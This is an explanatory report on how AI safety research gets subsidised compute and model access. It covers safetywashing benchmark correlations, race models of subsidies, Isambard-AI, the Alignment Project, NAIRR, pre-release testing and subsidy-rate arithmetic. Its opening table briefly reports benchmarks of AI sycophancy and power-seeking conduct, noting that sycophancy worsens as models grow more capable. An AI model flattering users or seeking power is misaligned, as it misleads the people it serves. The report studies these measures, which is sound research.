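| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment by age, gender or race | 33.2% |
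| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoiding repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score, and present ordinary progress as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a project that reduces it is working against the trend.

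These correlations help a reviewer judge a benchmark, but the reviewer cannot use them to decide the purpose of a project. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches the truth, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of correcting overconfidence in one model. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, either. The study's definition of safety research as work that improves safety separately from general ability is also open to dispute. A property such as truthfulness can matter a great deal for safety even if larger models acquire it anyway, although the case for subsidising work on it is then weaker.

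The models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may be quite different for current systems, but the method remains useful. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, and a funder could make this a condition of an award. For other projects, the reviewer can ask whether a larger model would do equally well on the proposed measure without any safety work.

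### When cheaper computing lowers safety

If safety and capability draw on the same computing, a subsidy can increase risk even when the recipient cares about safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who race to build a powerful AI system. Each one buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

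safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing that the developer puts into performance and safety. The exponents β and α determine how fast performance and safety grow with computing, and B and A are productivity factors. When θ is positive, better performance makes the system harder to keep safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds against the developer causing a disaster are s, so s = 3 means a 75% chance that it does not cause one. The winner gets a prize if no disaster happens, and everyone suffers a loss if one does.

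For identical developers who all pay the same price, cheaper computing lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, a θ of 0.5 improves the odds by about 19%. A θ of 2 lowers them by about 29%, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it.

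The choice of recipient matters when a funder can subsidise a single developer. A large enough subsidy pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards 100%, because rivals can hardly compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to the same developer can lower safety. The large subsidy is also awkward for a government, because it amounts to paying for a near-monopoly.

Suppose instead that one developer gets more performance from the same computing. When θ is high, subsidising this leader is safer than subsidising the laggard, because a laggard that catches up gives both developers a reason to cut corners. In one example where the subsidy would halve the price, subsidising neither developer is safest at the highest values of θ. When θ is low, subsidising the laggard can be better.

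Subsidising the more cautious developer does not always work either. Jensen and colleagues first define caution as believing that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more cautious developer is better than subsidising its rival, but subsidising a slightly more cautious one often reduces safety. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, subsidising the less cautious developer is often better, because its more cautious rival will sacrifice less safety to keep up.

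These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, computing is the only input, developers choose their spending simultaneously, and each knows the others' beliefs. The size of the prize does not depend on performance, and nobody can enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for selected values and describe their claims as "robust observations", not strict mathematical results. The true value of θ is unknown, so a government cannot use the model to determine whether a particular subsidy is safe.

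Most recipients of safety access are not in this race. A university group that tests other people's models, for example, has no frontier product to improve. Jensen and colleagues also note that an agent who cares purely about safety would not face the same considerations. Their model is more relevant when the recipient also develops frontier AI.

A purpose clause may not solve the problem for such a recipient. Suppose a developer already uses 100 chip-hours a week for safety and receives another 100 for safety alone. It can obey the clause by doing its old safety work with the free hours and moving its own hours to performance, so its safety work does not grow. The funder therefore needs to know how many hours the developer was already using for safety and require it to keep providing them. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying a stronger condition, in which developers commit to a certain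 level of safety in return for the discount.

### Reserving computing for safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that can direct how a single developer uses its computing. At the start, half of the computing goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The regulator wants to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it has to limit the services that customers lose and cannot delay any stage of progress by more than twelve months.

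In the main case, the regulator takes computing from customers and puts more of it into safety early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption from an example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, so neither figure is an estimate of the actual risk. If the starting probability is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

The overlap between safety and capability work affects how much service customers lose under this policy. Gan measured that loss as a total over time and tested what happens when the regulator sets fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. In the cases tested, setting shares this early causes little loss as long as safety work does not also advance capability. When it does, the loss from a fixed share changes, so learning about these spillovers changes which allocations the regulator can accept. This is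 probably because safety research that speeds up the frontier changes when better models reach customers, which changes the total service lost.

Gan assumes that the regulator can see what each unit of computing is used for and enforce the division, and that the developer has no aims of its own. In the main case, safety knowledge never becomes obsolete, half of the usual safety learning continues without dedicated computing, and the danger ends when capability reaches a fixed endpoint. Gan's model includes no active rivals, whereas Jensen and colleagues model a race. Neither paper tests its predictions against real subsidies.

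Gan acknowledges that telling safety research from capability research is hard in practice. A promise to reserve 15% of computing for safety is therefore incomplete until somebody decides which projects count. A developer that counts general improvements to instruction-following as safety research could reach 15% without changing what it does.

### Did Isambard-AI's purpose change?

A public facility's purpose can also shift after the funder has paid for it. Isambard-AI is a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and its government grant began in October 2023. According to the grant's project description, Isambard's *Schedule 4*, the money would support research on reducing frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies, including the government's AI taskforce. The overall aim was to provide more computing for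 AI research. Safety was at least a "significant" purpose, but it is hard to show that it was the "principal" one, because the government might have bought the machine for general research alone.

By June 2025 the emphasis had changed. The government notice *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects that needed Isambard-AI. The priorities were fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. The notice did not list safety as a priority, though an alignment study might have qualified as fundamental AI research.

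The government then doubled the computing time for start-ups that its Sovereign AI Fund supports, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The time comes from the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI and a Cambridge machine called Dawn, but which machine the start-ups use is not specified. The announcement gives economic reasons, chiefly to help British firms grow and to keep AI development in the country. Subsidy law sets separate limits on what these firms may receive.

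The stated purpose has widened. The 2023 grant never reserved Isambard-AI for safety, and neither later announcement withdrew the safety aim. But the grant did not list companies among the users, so the offer to start-ups goes further than a change of research priorities.

The practical effect depends on who gets the machine time. Start-ups requested more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. Isambard-AI has 5,444 chips, which could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year running nonstop. Some requests may not be granted, and the government is expanding the programme, but demand on this scale could leave less time for safety researchers. Annual figures for the hours each group requested and received would show whether safety researchers are getting less time. An auditor should also score each award separately, because a start-up's drug-discovery model and a university's alignment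 study can run on the same chips.

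## Tracing who pays, who supplies and who chooses the recipients

A study can have a genuine safety purpose even when a company pays for it, supplies its own model and chooses the researcher, but it is harder to trust than a study in which three separate organisations do those things. A diagram showing who pays, who supplies the model and who chooses the researcher is usually the quickest way to find out how separate these roles are.

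### Drawing the flow

An auditor can start by drawing a box for each party: the funder, the supplier, anyone who administers the money, the selection panel, the institution that signs the agreement and the research group. Arrows between the boxes show money, services and decisions. The auditor labels each money arrow with an amount and a date, and each service arrow with the credits, model access or machine time provided, in whatever unit the agreement uses. Decision arrows run from anyone who can choose, refuse, stop or change the work to the group it affects. People tend to leave these out because decisions don't appear on invoices.

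Suppose a foundation pays a developer $50,000 for API credits and passes the credits to a university group. The group receives the service from the developer but never receives the money. The foundation chose the group, but the developer also has some control over its access, because it can close the group's account for breaking the usage policy. The foundation can list a $50,000 grant and the developer can book a $50,000 sale. Both records are correct, but adding them together would count the same $50,000 twice.

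### Four channels

| Channel | Who pays | Who supplies | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to researcher | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Donor buying from a developer | The donor | The developer | The donor |
| Government fund with company contributions | Government, companies and other donors | Suppliers the grantees choose, or companies that donate credits | A public panel, sometimes with the funders |
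| Public facility | Taxpayers, sometimes with company gifts | The facility, or companies that donate credits | The facility or a public agency |

In the direct channel, which includes the Anthropic and OpenAI credit programmes, one company can refuse an applicant, withdraw access and influence the topic. The advantage is that nobody else has to approve the award.

When a donor buys the access, the donor decides which projects and researchers to fund. The developer has much less influence over the choice of researcher, but it still controls the model. It can enforce its usage policy, retire the version under study or refuse to allow fine-tuning. Unlike a cash grant, credits bought from a single developer are tied assistance, which the recipient can spend only with a named supplier, even though the donor has nothing to gain from the sale.

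A government fund puts a public panel between the company and the researcher. A company that contributes to the fund may have little say over any one project but considerable influence over whether the fund can afford another round. How much say it has depends on whether contributors can score applications and on what the grant agreement lets them do afterwards.

Developers have the least control over a public facility that runs open-weight models, because they cannot recall weights that the facility has already downloaded. The government matters more here because it can change who gets machine time, as it did with Isambard-AI. If the facility also hands out donated API credits, the developer has the same control over the models available through those credits as it has in the direct channel.

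### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a part of the British government that tests advanced models. It is a useful example because governments, foundations, investors and AI companies all contribute. The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

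By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

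#### Who chose the projects

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI checked their eligibility, and its research sponsors, the experts it assigns to proposals, judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving the plan and budget with a sponsor. A different panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board, rather than the sponsors, made the decisions. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) explains that AISI kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to write.

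The contributing companies' influence is less clear. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI denies that its money affected selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the $7.5 million grant (the same £5.6 million) as paying for additional projects that had already passed expert review. The dates support this for the first round, since full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. They don't show whether Anthropic and AWS, which joined at the start, influenced selection. It is not clear which funders, if any, used their right to score applications.

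The fund's outside advisers should also have arrows, perhaps dotted ones, because they guide its research focus. One of them, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero, which is one of the 60 grantees. This overlap does not show that Bengio had any say in the award, since advising on priorities is different from voting on grants and AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. An auditor should still ask how AISI handled the overlap.

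#### Who controls the work afterwards

AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. This lets AISI stop paying if a project goes wrong, but a small group needs enough cash to start. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. Grantees own what they develop but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it.

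The AI Security Institute will not negotiate its standard agreement, but other funders may set different terms, according to its *How to apply*. Restrictions on publication also depend on the funder and the project. An auditor should read the publication terms closely, because a company that did not choose the researcher might still be able to delay the paper.

Companies that apply face extra checks and terms from the funders. They may also receive venture investment in exchange for shares, rather than the grants that universities and nonprofits typically get. A company that does take a grant may be limited to £315,000 over three financial years under British subsidy law.

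#### Which parts are assistance

| Support | What the recipient gives in return | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, usually £50,000 to £1 million | Reports, results and a licence to use them | Assistance |
| Cloud or API credits | The same, and the recipient must use a particular supplier | Assistance at an estimated value, marked as tied |
| Venture investment | Shares in the company | Investment, unless the terms are better than the market would offer |

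AISI says the venture funding follows the standard model. If an investor pays £500,000 for shares worth £500,000, the company receives no subsidy, however useful its safety product may be. If the investor knowingly overpays to keep a safety company in business, only the excess is a subsidy. AISI calls all 60 first-round recipients grant awardees, so any venture money they receive is probably in addition to their grants.

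*Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), written for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, presents the £5 million in AWS credits as an addition to the original £15 million. Neither government announcement of the £27 million total breaks it down into cash and credits. Until AISI publishes a breakdown, an auditor should keep the credits on a separate line and note that they may overlap with the £27 million.

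Canada's contribution could also be counted twice if someone added CIFAR's awards to the British total. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR, offered up to $1 million for Canadian research only. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that two of its researchers each received $165,000 for a year, plus computing resources. It attributes the money to CIFAR's programme but also describes the awards as part of the Alignment Project.

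#### The second round

In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government expected a second round of Alignment Project funding to open that summer. By August AISI was reporting in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. One possible reason is that the money had run out. AISI had described the £27 million as available in February but later described over £27 million as awarded in the first round, though the change may only be loose wording. Either way, a record of support should include the first round and leave out the second.

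### When the money comes back

Funding is circular when part of a company's contribution returns to it as sales. For example, a developer might give $1 million to a safety fund, which awards all of it to researchers. If the researchers spend $600,000 on salaries and $400,000 on the developer's models at the normal price, the developer gets $400,000 back, so its net cash contribution is $600,000. It also bears the cost of running the models.

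| Party | What it may report | What it should not report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 million given to the fund, with $400,000 returning as sales | $1.4 million of support, made up of the gift and the model use |
| Fund | $1 million received and $1 million awarded | $2 million of support |
| Researchers | $1 million in grants, including $400,000 spent with the developer | The $400,000 as a further gift from the developer |
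| Anyone adding up national support | $1 million | The sum of the other reports |

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to choose one point on the diagram and count only what passes through it. Payments into the fund total $1 million, and so do grants out of it. Both figures count the same money, so a table can use either but should not add them.

The developer would have had the same amount of cash left if it had given the researchers $600,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits. But the researchers would have been worse off, because cash let them buy from a rival, and that freedom is worth something even if they chose the donor's product. If the grant agreement requires them to buy from the donor, the $400,000 is in effect a gift of credits, and the donor should describe it that way.

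Most funds have several contributors, and nobody can tell whose dollar paid for which prompt. Suppose a developer provides $1 million of a $10 million fund, and the researchers spend $1.2 million on its models. The developer has received $200,000 more than it gave. It may not have planned this, and the researchers may have chosen its models on merit. But a press release that mentions only the $1 million would leave out the $1.2 million the developer received, which most readers would want to know about.

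The Alignment Project's rules allow circular spending. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets grantees spend their money on software licences and cloud computing that the research needs. A grantee could therefore buy model access from OpenAI or computing from AWS, both of which support the fund. The guidance does prevent one kind of double counting by barring grantees from claiming contributions in kind as costs. If AWS gives a group £20,000 in credits, for example, the group cannot also charge that £20,000 to its grant. To measure the circular spending, the institute would need grantees to add a line to their financial reports showing how much they spent with each contributing company.

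### Company gifts through a public allocator

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) shows how company contributions can reach researchers through a public body. The National Science Foundation says it launched a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects.

The companies supply services to researchers through the NAIRR, possibly without any money changing hands. A company can still limit what its contribution is used for. The NAIRR pilot distributed both OpenAI credits for safety work and Anthropic credits that excluded it, so using a public allocator did not remove the donors' influence over topics. The company also sets the usage policy and decides whether to give again.

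The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but the NSF is now turning it into a longer-term service. On 1 September the NSF announced a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate private, federal and academic suppliers, build a single national portal and take over suitable functions from the pilot, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026).

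The NAIRR still has no permanent basis in law. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish it. A future NSF director could therefore cut it back without Congress having to repeal a law, and anyone planning a project that needs several years of access should allow for that.

An auditor should also check what each sum pays for. The call for proposals offered a single agreement worth $35 million to run the centre, according to NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. This pays for coordination and support, so the auditor should not record it as computing time. Likewise, under the NSF's new $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, the NSF will pay for coordination, staff development and training, while universities, states,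 charities and companies pool resources to build and run the computers. Neither programme is specifically for safety research.

Public money may also fall short at the frontier. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants to give many researchers access to the level just below. That is a sensible use of a limited budget for most science, but it leaves a public allocator dependent on developers' donations for research on the newest closed models. Developers then have more power to set conditions, because nobody else can supply what they donate.

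### Access that flows from company to state

When governments test models before release, companies give them access. AISI, which employs more than 100 technical people, tells prospective staff that they will have "priority access to top models". It has announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar role. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It shares the initials CAISI with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so records should spell out both names.

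A state's access to an unreleased model can meet the definition of safety access, but the model has no market price for comparison. An auditor should instead record which model the state received, how long it had access, and what it was allowed to do with the model.

The company also receives a service from the state, because public employees look for faults in its product before customers find them, work that a private firm would charge for. The diagram should therefore have an arrow for this service next to the one for access. The testing is still not a commercial deal, because the government wants the results for its own reasons, but the developer is not simply doing the state a favour.

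Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides how much to show. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported in 2025 that a lack of direct access to weights and training data had limited AISI's tests of models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some later tests may have gone deeper. The state has more ways to respond to a refusal than a university, since it can propose a law or buy from another company, but it still cannot test the model without access to it.

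AISI both tests OpenAI's models and leads a fund that grew by £5.6 million because of OpenAI. The money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testing team, and there is no sign that it has affected any test. Still, an official who wanted OpenAI's support for another funding round would have a reason to avoid a public dispute with the company. Separating the people who raise money from those who publish test results would reduce that risk.

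### What evaluators accept from developers

Some evaluators accept payment, which OpenAI offers to every outside assessor of its unreleased models. Payment lets a small organisation hire specialists and take the time to do the work properly, but it also makes the developer a customer that the evaluator could lose.

METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because METR had received confidential information. OpenAI therefore had power over publication even though METR refused payment, but the disclosure at least let readers take that into account.

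An evaluator can test open-weight models on its own machines without paying for access, receiving it free or getting the developer's approval. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. But tests of open models are a poor guide to a closed model that comes out next week. An evaluator could buy ordinary access to closed models after release, but the company can still close the account, as Midjourney did to researchers studying copyright.

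Critics of cooperative testing worry that an evaluator who needs access to a developer's next model will go easy on the current one. The developer can apply pressure without making threats, by offering less time, agreeing only to narrower questions or inviting someone else. The evaluator may start to avoid certain subjects without being told to, and a reader of the final report would have no way to notice.

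The reply is that an evaluator who refuses all cooperation with developers will miss things, because she cannot switch off a closed model's filters, read its activations or test it before release. A cautious report based on deep access may reveal more danger than an outspoken one based on a public chatbot. This seems right for questions about unreleased systems or a model's internals. The argument is much weaker for questions an outsider can answer by sending prompts, such as whether a released model gives worse advice to people who write in dialect. Someone studying that has little reason to accept a developer's control over publication.

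Public or charitable funding can pay evaluators' salaries, so that nobody loses their job over a critical report, but it cannot give them access to a closed model. An auditor should therefore record dependence on money separately from dependence on access. An organisation that studies several developers' models and gets its income elsewhere could probably keep working if one developer withdrew access, whereas a group whose only project is a contract with that developer would lose both its income and access to the models it studies.

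## Calculating how large the subsidy is

Tracing the channel shows who bears the cost of safety access, but not how large that cost is. Subtracting the bill from the list price gives a quick answer, which is often too high. A better calculation starts from the benchmark price:

subsidy rate = (B − P) / B

The subsidy is the benchmark price (what a comparable commercial buyer would pay) minus the price the recipient pays. If the benchmark price is $100 and the recipient pays $40, the subsidy is $60, a rate of 60% of the benchmark price. Free access always has a rate of 100%, however little is given, so a record needs to include the amount as well as the rate.

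P includes anything of value the recipient gives in return. If a group pays $4,000 and writes a test report that the supplier would have paid a contractor $3,000 for, P is $7,000. Letting the recipient pay later also makes a deal more generous, though this matters more in aid statisticians' loan calculations than for a bill of this size.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group spends a year testing how a model behaves. It sends the model 2 billion tokens and gets 400 million back. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs 2,000 × $4 = $8,000 and the output costs 400 × $20 = $8,000, so the list value is $16,000. The group pays $4,000.

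Those were Anthropic's published prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in early December 2026, and OpenAI lists the same rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The total depends heavily on the model. The same tokens would cost $8,000 at OpenAI's listed rates for the newer GPT-6 Sol and $40,000 on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 and $50 per million tokens according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Most of the other figures are assumptions:

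| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read and written | 2 billion and 400 million | Assumed |
| Price per million tokens | $4 and $20 | Published list price of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| List value | $16,000 | Calculated, at standard speed and with no discounts |
| Price the group pays | $4,000 | Assumed |
| Price comparable buyers pay | $12,000 | Assumed |
| Supplier's added cost of serving the group | $5,000 | Assumed |
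| What the same capacity would have sold for | $12,000 | Assumed |

The group pays $4,000, which is 75% off the $16,000 list price. But comparable buyers would have paid $12,000, so the subsidy is $8,000 and the subsidy rate is 66.7% ($8,000 divided by $12,000).

The supplier spends $5,000 that it would not otherwise have spent and receives $4,000, so it loses $1,000. If it had to turn away a customer who would have paid $12,000 for the same capacity, it gives up $8,000. Serving that customer would also have cost $5,000, so the $8,000 already includes the $1,000 loss, and adding the two would count the loss twice.

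The $8,000 figure also depends on the supplier having no spare capacity. If its chips would otherwise have been idle, it gives up only $1,000. It might also rent more chips and keep both customers. If the extra capacity cost $7,000, the supplier would lose $3,000 on the group.

### Which figure to report

| Value of the access | Amount | Amount less the $4,000 paid | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $16,000 | $12,000 | A rough upper limit when no better price is available |
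| Price paid by comparable buyers | $12,000 | $8,000 | The recipient's accounts |
| Supplier's added cost | $5,000 | $1,000 | The donor's report of what it spent; a competition review |
| Opportunity cost | $12,000 | $8,000 | A second figure in the donor's report, if capacity was short |

#### The recipient's accounts

A recipient should normally use the price that comparable buyers pay, so that its accounts show what the research would have cost without help. In the example, the group would record $12,000 of spending on model use, made up of $4,000 in cash and an $8,000 gift.

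Under American accounting rules, nonprofits also generally record gifts in kind at fair value, which is roughly what the gift would sell for in an ordinary transaction on that date. A 2020 Financial Accounting Standards Board standard requires them to show such gifts separately from cash and explain how they valued them. British charities instead value donated services and facilities at what they would have been willing to pay for an equivalent benefit on the open market, which could be well below $12,000 for a group that would never have bought so many tokens.

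These rules suit donated office space or legal advice better than API credits, so an accountant has to decide whether credits are a good, a service or the use of a facility. That decision can change what the public sees, because the contributions reported on Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authority, exclude donated services and discounts on services. A charity could therefore correctly count the same $8,000 as income in its accounts and leave it out of the contributions on its return.

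The recorded value of the credits also depends on the date. An American nonprofit that must meet a condition before it is entitled to credits, such as finishing a first stage of work, records the gift only after meeting it. A group that records credits as an asset when it receives them has to write off any that expire.

#### The donor's report

A foundation that buys credits for a researcher can report the cash it paid. A developer that gives away its own service should report its added cost, which in the example is $1,000 after subtracting the group's payment, because that is the closest equivalent to a cash gift. It can also list the recipient's $8,000 benefit on a separate line. If the developer was turning customers away, it has good reason to report the opportunity cost too, with evidence that it was short of capacity.

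In most press releases, companies value donated services more generously than American tax law allows. A company that donates services cannot deduct their market value as a charitable gift, though it can usually deduct the costs of providing them as business expenses.

#### A competition review

To judge whether a powerful supplier is selling below cost to drive out rivals, the European Commission usually compares the price with average avoidable cost, which is what the supplier would have saved per unit by not producing the extra output. Here the avoidable cost is $5,000 and the price is $4,000, so the supplier is selling below cost.

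That alone does not make the deal unlawful. European rules on predatory pricing apply only to dominant companies, and in the United States a claimant must also show that the supplier could later recover its losses. A $1,000 loss on one research group would not drive a competitor out of business, so a reviewer would look at all the supplier's credits, including those for start-ups. If public money pays for the discount, the recipient may face separate legal limits on subsidies, and an auditor would then need to know the value of the benefit as well as the supplier's cost.

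### Finding the benchmark

The $12,000 is the hardest number in the example to find. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and OpenAI's *API Pricing* directs customers with larger workloads to the company's sales team. Outsiders can rarely see the terms either company agrees to.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market listing papers that cheaper new models and contractual discounts together reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Some customers clearly pay less than they used to, but the $600 million can't be used to calculate an ordinary buyer's discount, because it mixes two causes and measures a change between quarters.

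The 25% discount in the example may be too generous. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. A buyer of $16,000 in tokens is small by comparison and might get no volume discount. The benchmark would then be the list price, and the subsidy rate would be 75% after all.

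An auditor can ask the supplier for a written quote for a commercial buyer with the same usage, or compare recent invoices from similar organisations. If neither is available, estimating a range for the commercial price is better than guessing a single figure. For example, if the recipient paid $4,000 and the commercial price is between $8,000 and $16,000, the subsidy rate is between 50% and 75%.

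#### Discounts that anyone can get

The lower end of that range is the batch price, which is half the standard price at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the group sends a fixed set of prompts and can wait for the replies, any commercial buyer could do the same work for $8,000. The group pays $4,000, so the subsidy rate is 50%. If comparable buyers could also get 25% off the batch price, which is another assumption, the benchmark falls to $6,000 and the rate to 33.3%.

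Caching, which stores text for reuse, can reduce the benchmark further. Many tests begin every prompt with the same long instructions, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached input to Opus 5.5, instead of $4. If half of the group's input were cached, the list value would fall from $16,000 to about $12,200, plus a small charge for storage. An auditor should therefore value the usage from the itemised bill, which shows these categories, rather than multiply all the tokens by the headline price.

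A careless or self-interested donor can also pick a benchmark price that is too high. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much in its fast mode, so the same tokens would cost $32,000 in that mode. That price is relevant only if the group needed the speed.

Promotions cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) states that a promotional price is not a list price, so if Anthropic offered every customer 20% off for a month, a calculation based on the list price would count the discount as a subsidy.

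Whether a research discount lowers B or counts as part of the subsidy depends on who can get it. Anthropic says academic and research discounts might be available. If any university department can get 25% off, the discounted price is the normal price for a university, so B falls. If only safety projects can get it, the discount is part of the subsidy and B doesn't change. One way to tell is to ask what a chemistry department with the same usage would pay.

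### Credits that expire and prices that change

A delay in hiring or ethics review can use up part of an award before the work starts. OpenAI, for example, does not extend or renew its research credits.

Suppose the group paid its $4,000 in advance for credits with a list value of $16,000, but used only $10,000 of them before the rest expired. Comparable buyers would have paid $7,500 for what it used. The subsidy was therefore $3,500, a rate of 46.7%, instead of the $8,000 it would have been if the group had used all the credits. If the cost of serving the group fell in proportion, the supplier spent $3,125 and made a profit of $875, though it might still describe the deal as a donation. If the group had used less than a third of the credits, it would have paid more than the benchmark price.

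Free credits need a different check, because the rate stays at 100% even if the recipient uses almost nothing. If a programme makes 100 awards of $1,000 and recipients use $60,000 of the credits, it should report both the $100,000 awarded and the $60,000 used.

Prices can also change during an award. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic listed Opus 5 at $5 and $25 per million tokens, a quarter more than the current price of Opus 5.5. If the group had used Opus 5 for the first half of its tokens and Opus 5.5 for the rest, the list value would have been $10,000 + $8,000 = $18,000. The simplest method is to value each month's usage at that month's price. After a price cut, $10,000 in credits buys more tokens, while a fixed number of tokens is worth less.

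A large enough cut can remove the subsidy. If the group could do its work equally well on GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's API charged the listed rates of $2 and $10 with the usual 50% batch discount, the same number of tokens would cost $4,000. The group would then be paying the market price for a model that serves its purpose. This comparison would not apply to a study of Claude itself, because no other company's model could substitute for it.

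Token prices can mislead when a study switches models. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6 did in August, but the same text would cost about 4% more (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Models can also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The list price fell by only 20%. For a long study, the cost per completed test is a better measure than the cost per million tokens.

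### Usage the group would have bought anyway

The formula gives the size of the subsidy but not its additionality, which is how much extra work it produces. If the group had only $4,000 to spend, it could have bought a third of the tokens at the benchmark price, so the subsidy pays for the other two thirds.

A richer group might have paid the full $12,000. It gets the same $8,000 subsidy at the same 66.7% rate, but it runs no extra tests and has $8,000 left for other things. In this case, the supplier loses $8,000 that the group would have paid, even if its chips would otherwise have been idle.

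A group's earlier bills and any budget it wrote before the offer are good evidence of what it would have bought. The auditor should also leave out of the subsidy anything that comes with a product the group already pays for, such as the monthly API credits included in Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions.

Applicants know more than funders about how much help they need, and they have a reason to exaggerate. In *Revealing the Subsidy*, González (2026) examines this problem in development finance, where public lenders negotiate one by one with companies that want support to invest in fragile states. González proposes an auction based on the present value of the support each company requires, similar to a method governments use for road concessions.

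A funder could try something like this for safety work that several groups could do equally well, such as running a fixed set of tests on ten models. The group that needed the fewest credits would win. This method would be a poor way to choose between original research proposals, because the cheapest project may be the least useful.

### Models that nobody can buy

An unreleased model has no comparable buyers, so B does not exist. Putting P = 0 into the formula still gives a rate of 100%, but this shows only that the evaluator paid nothing.

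The price of the finished product is an unreliable measure of what pre-release access is worth. An evaluator may be using an early version with its filters off, which the company would not sell at any price. The company may also change the model or its price before launch, or cancel the launch. And a large part of the benefit is seeing the model weeks before anyone else does, which does not depend on the number of tokens used.

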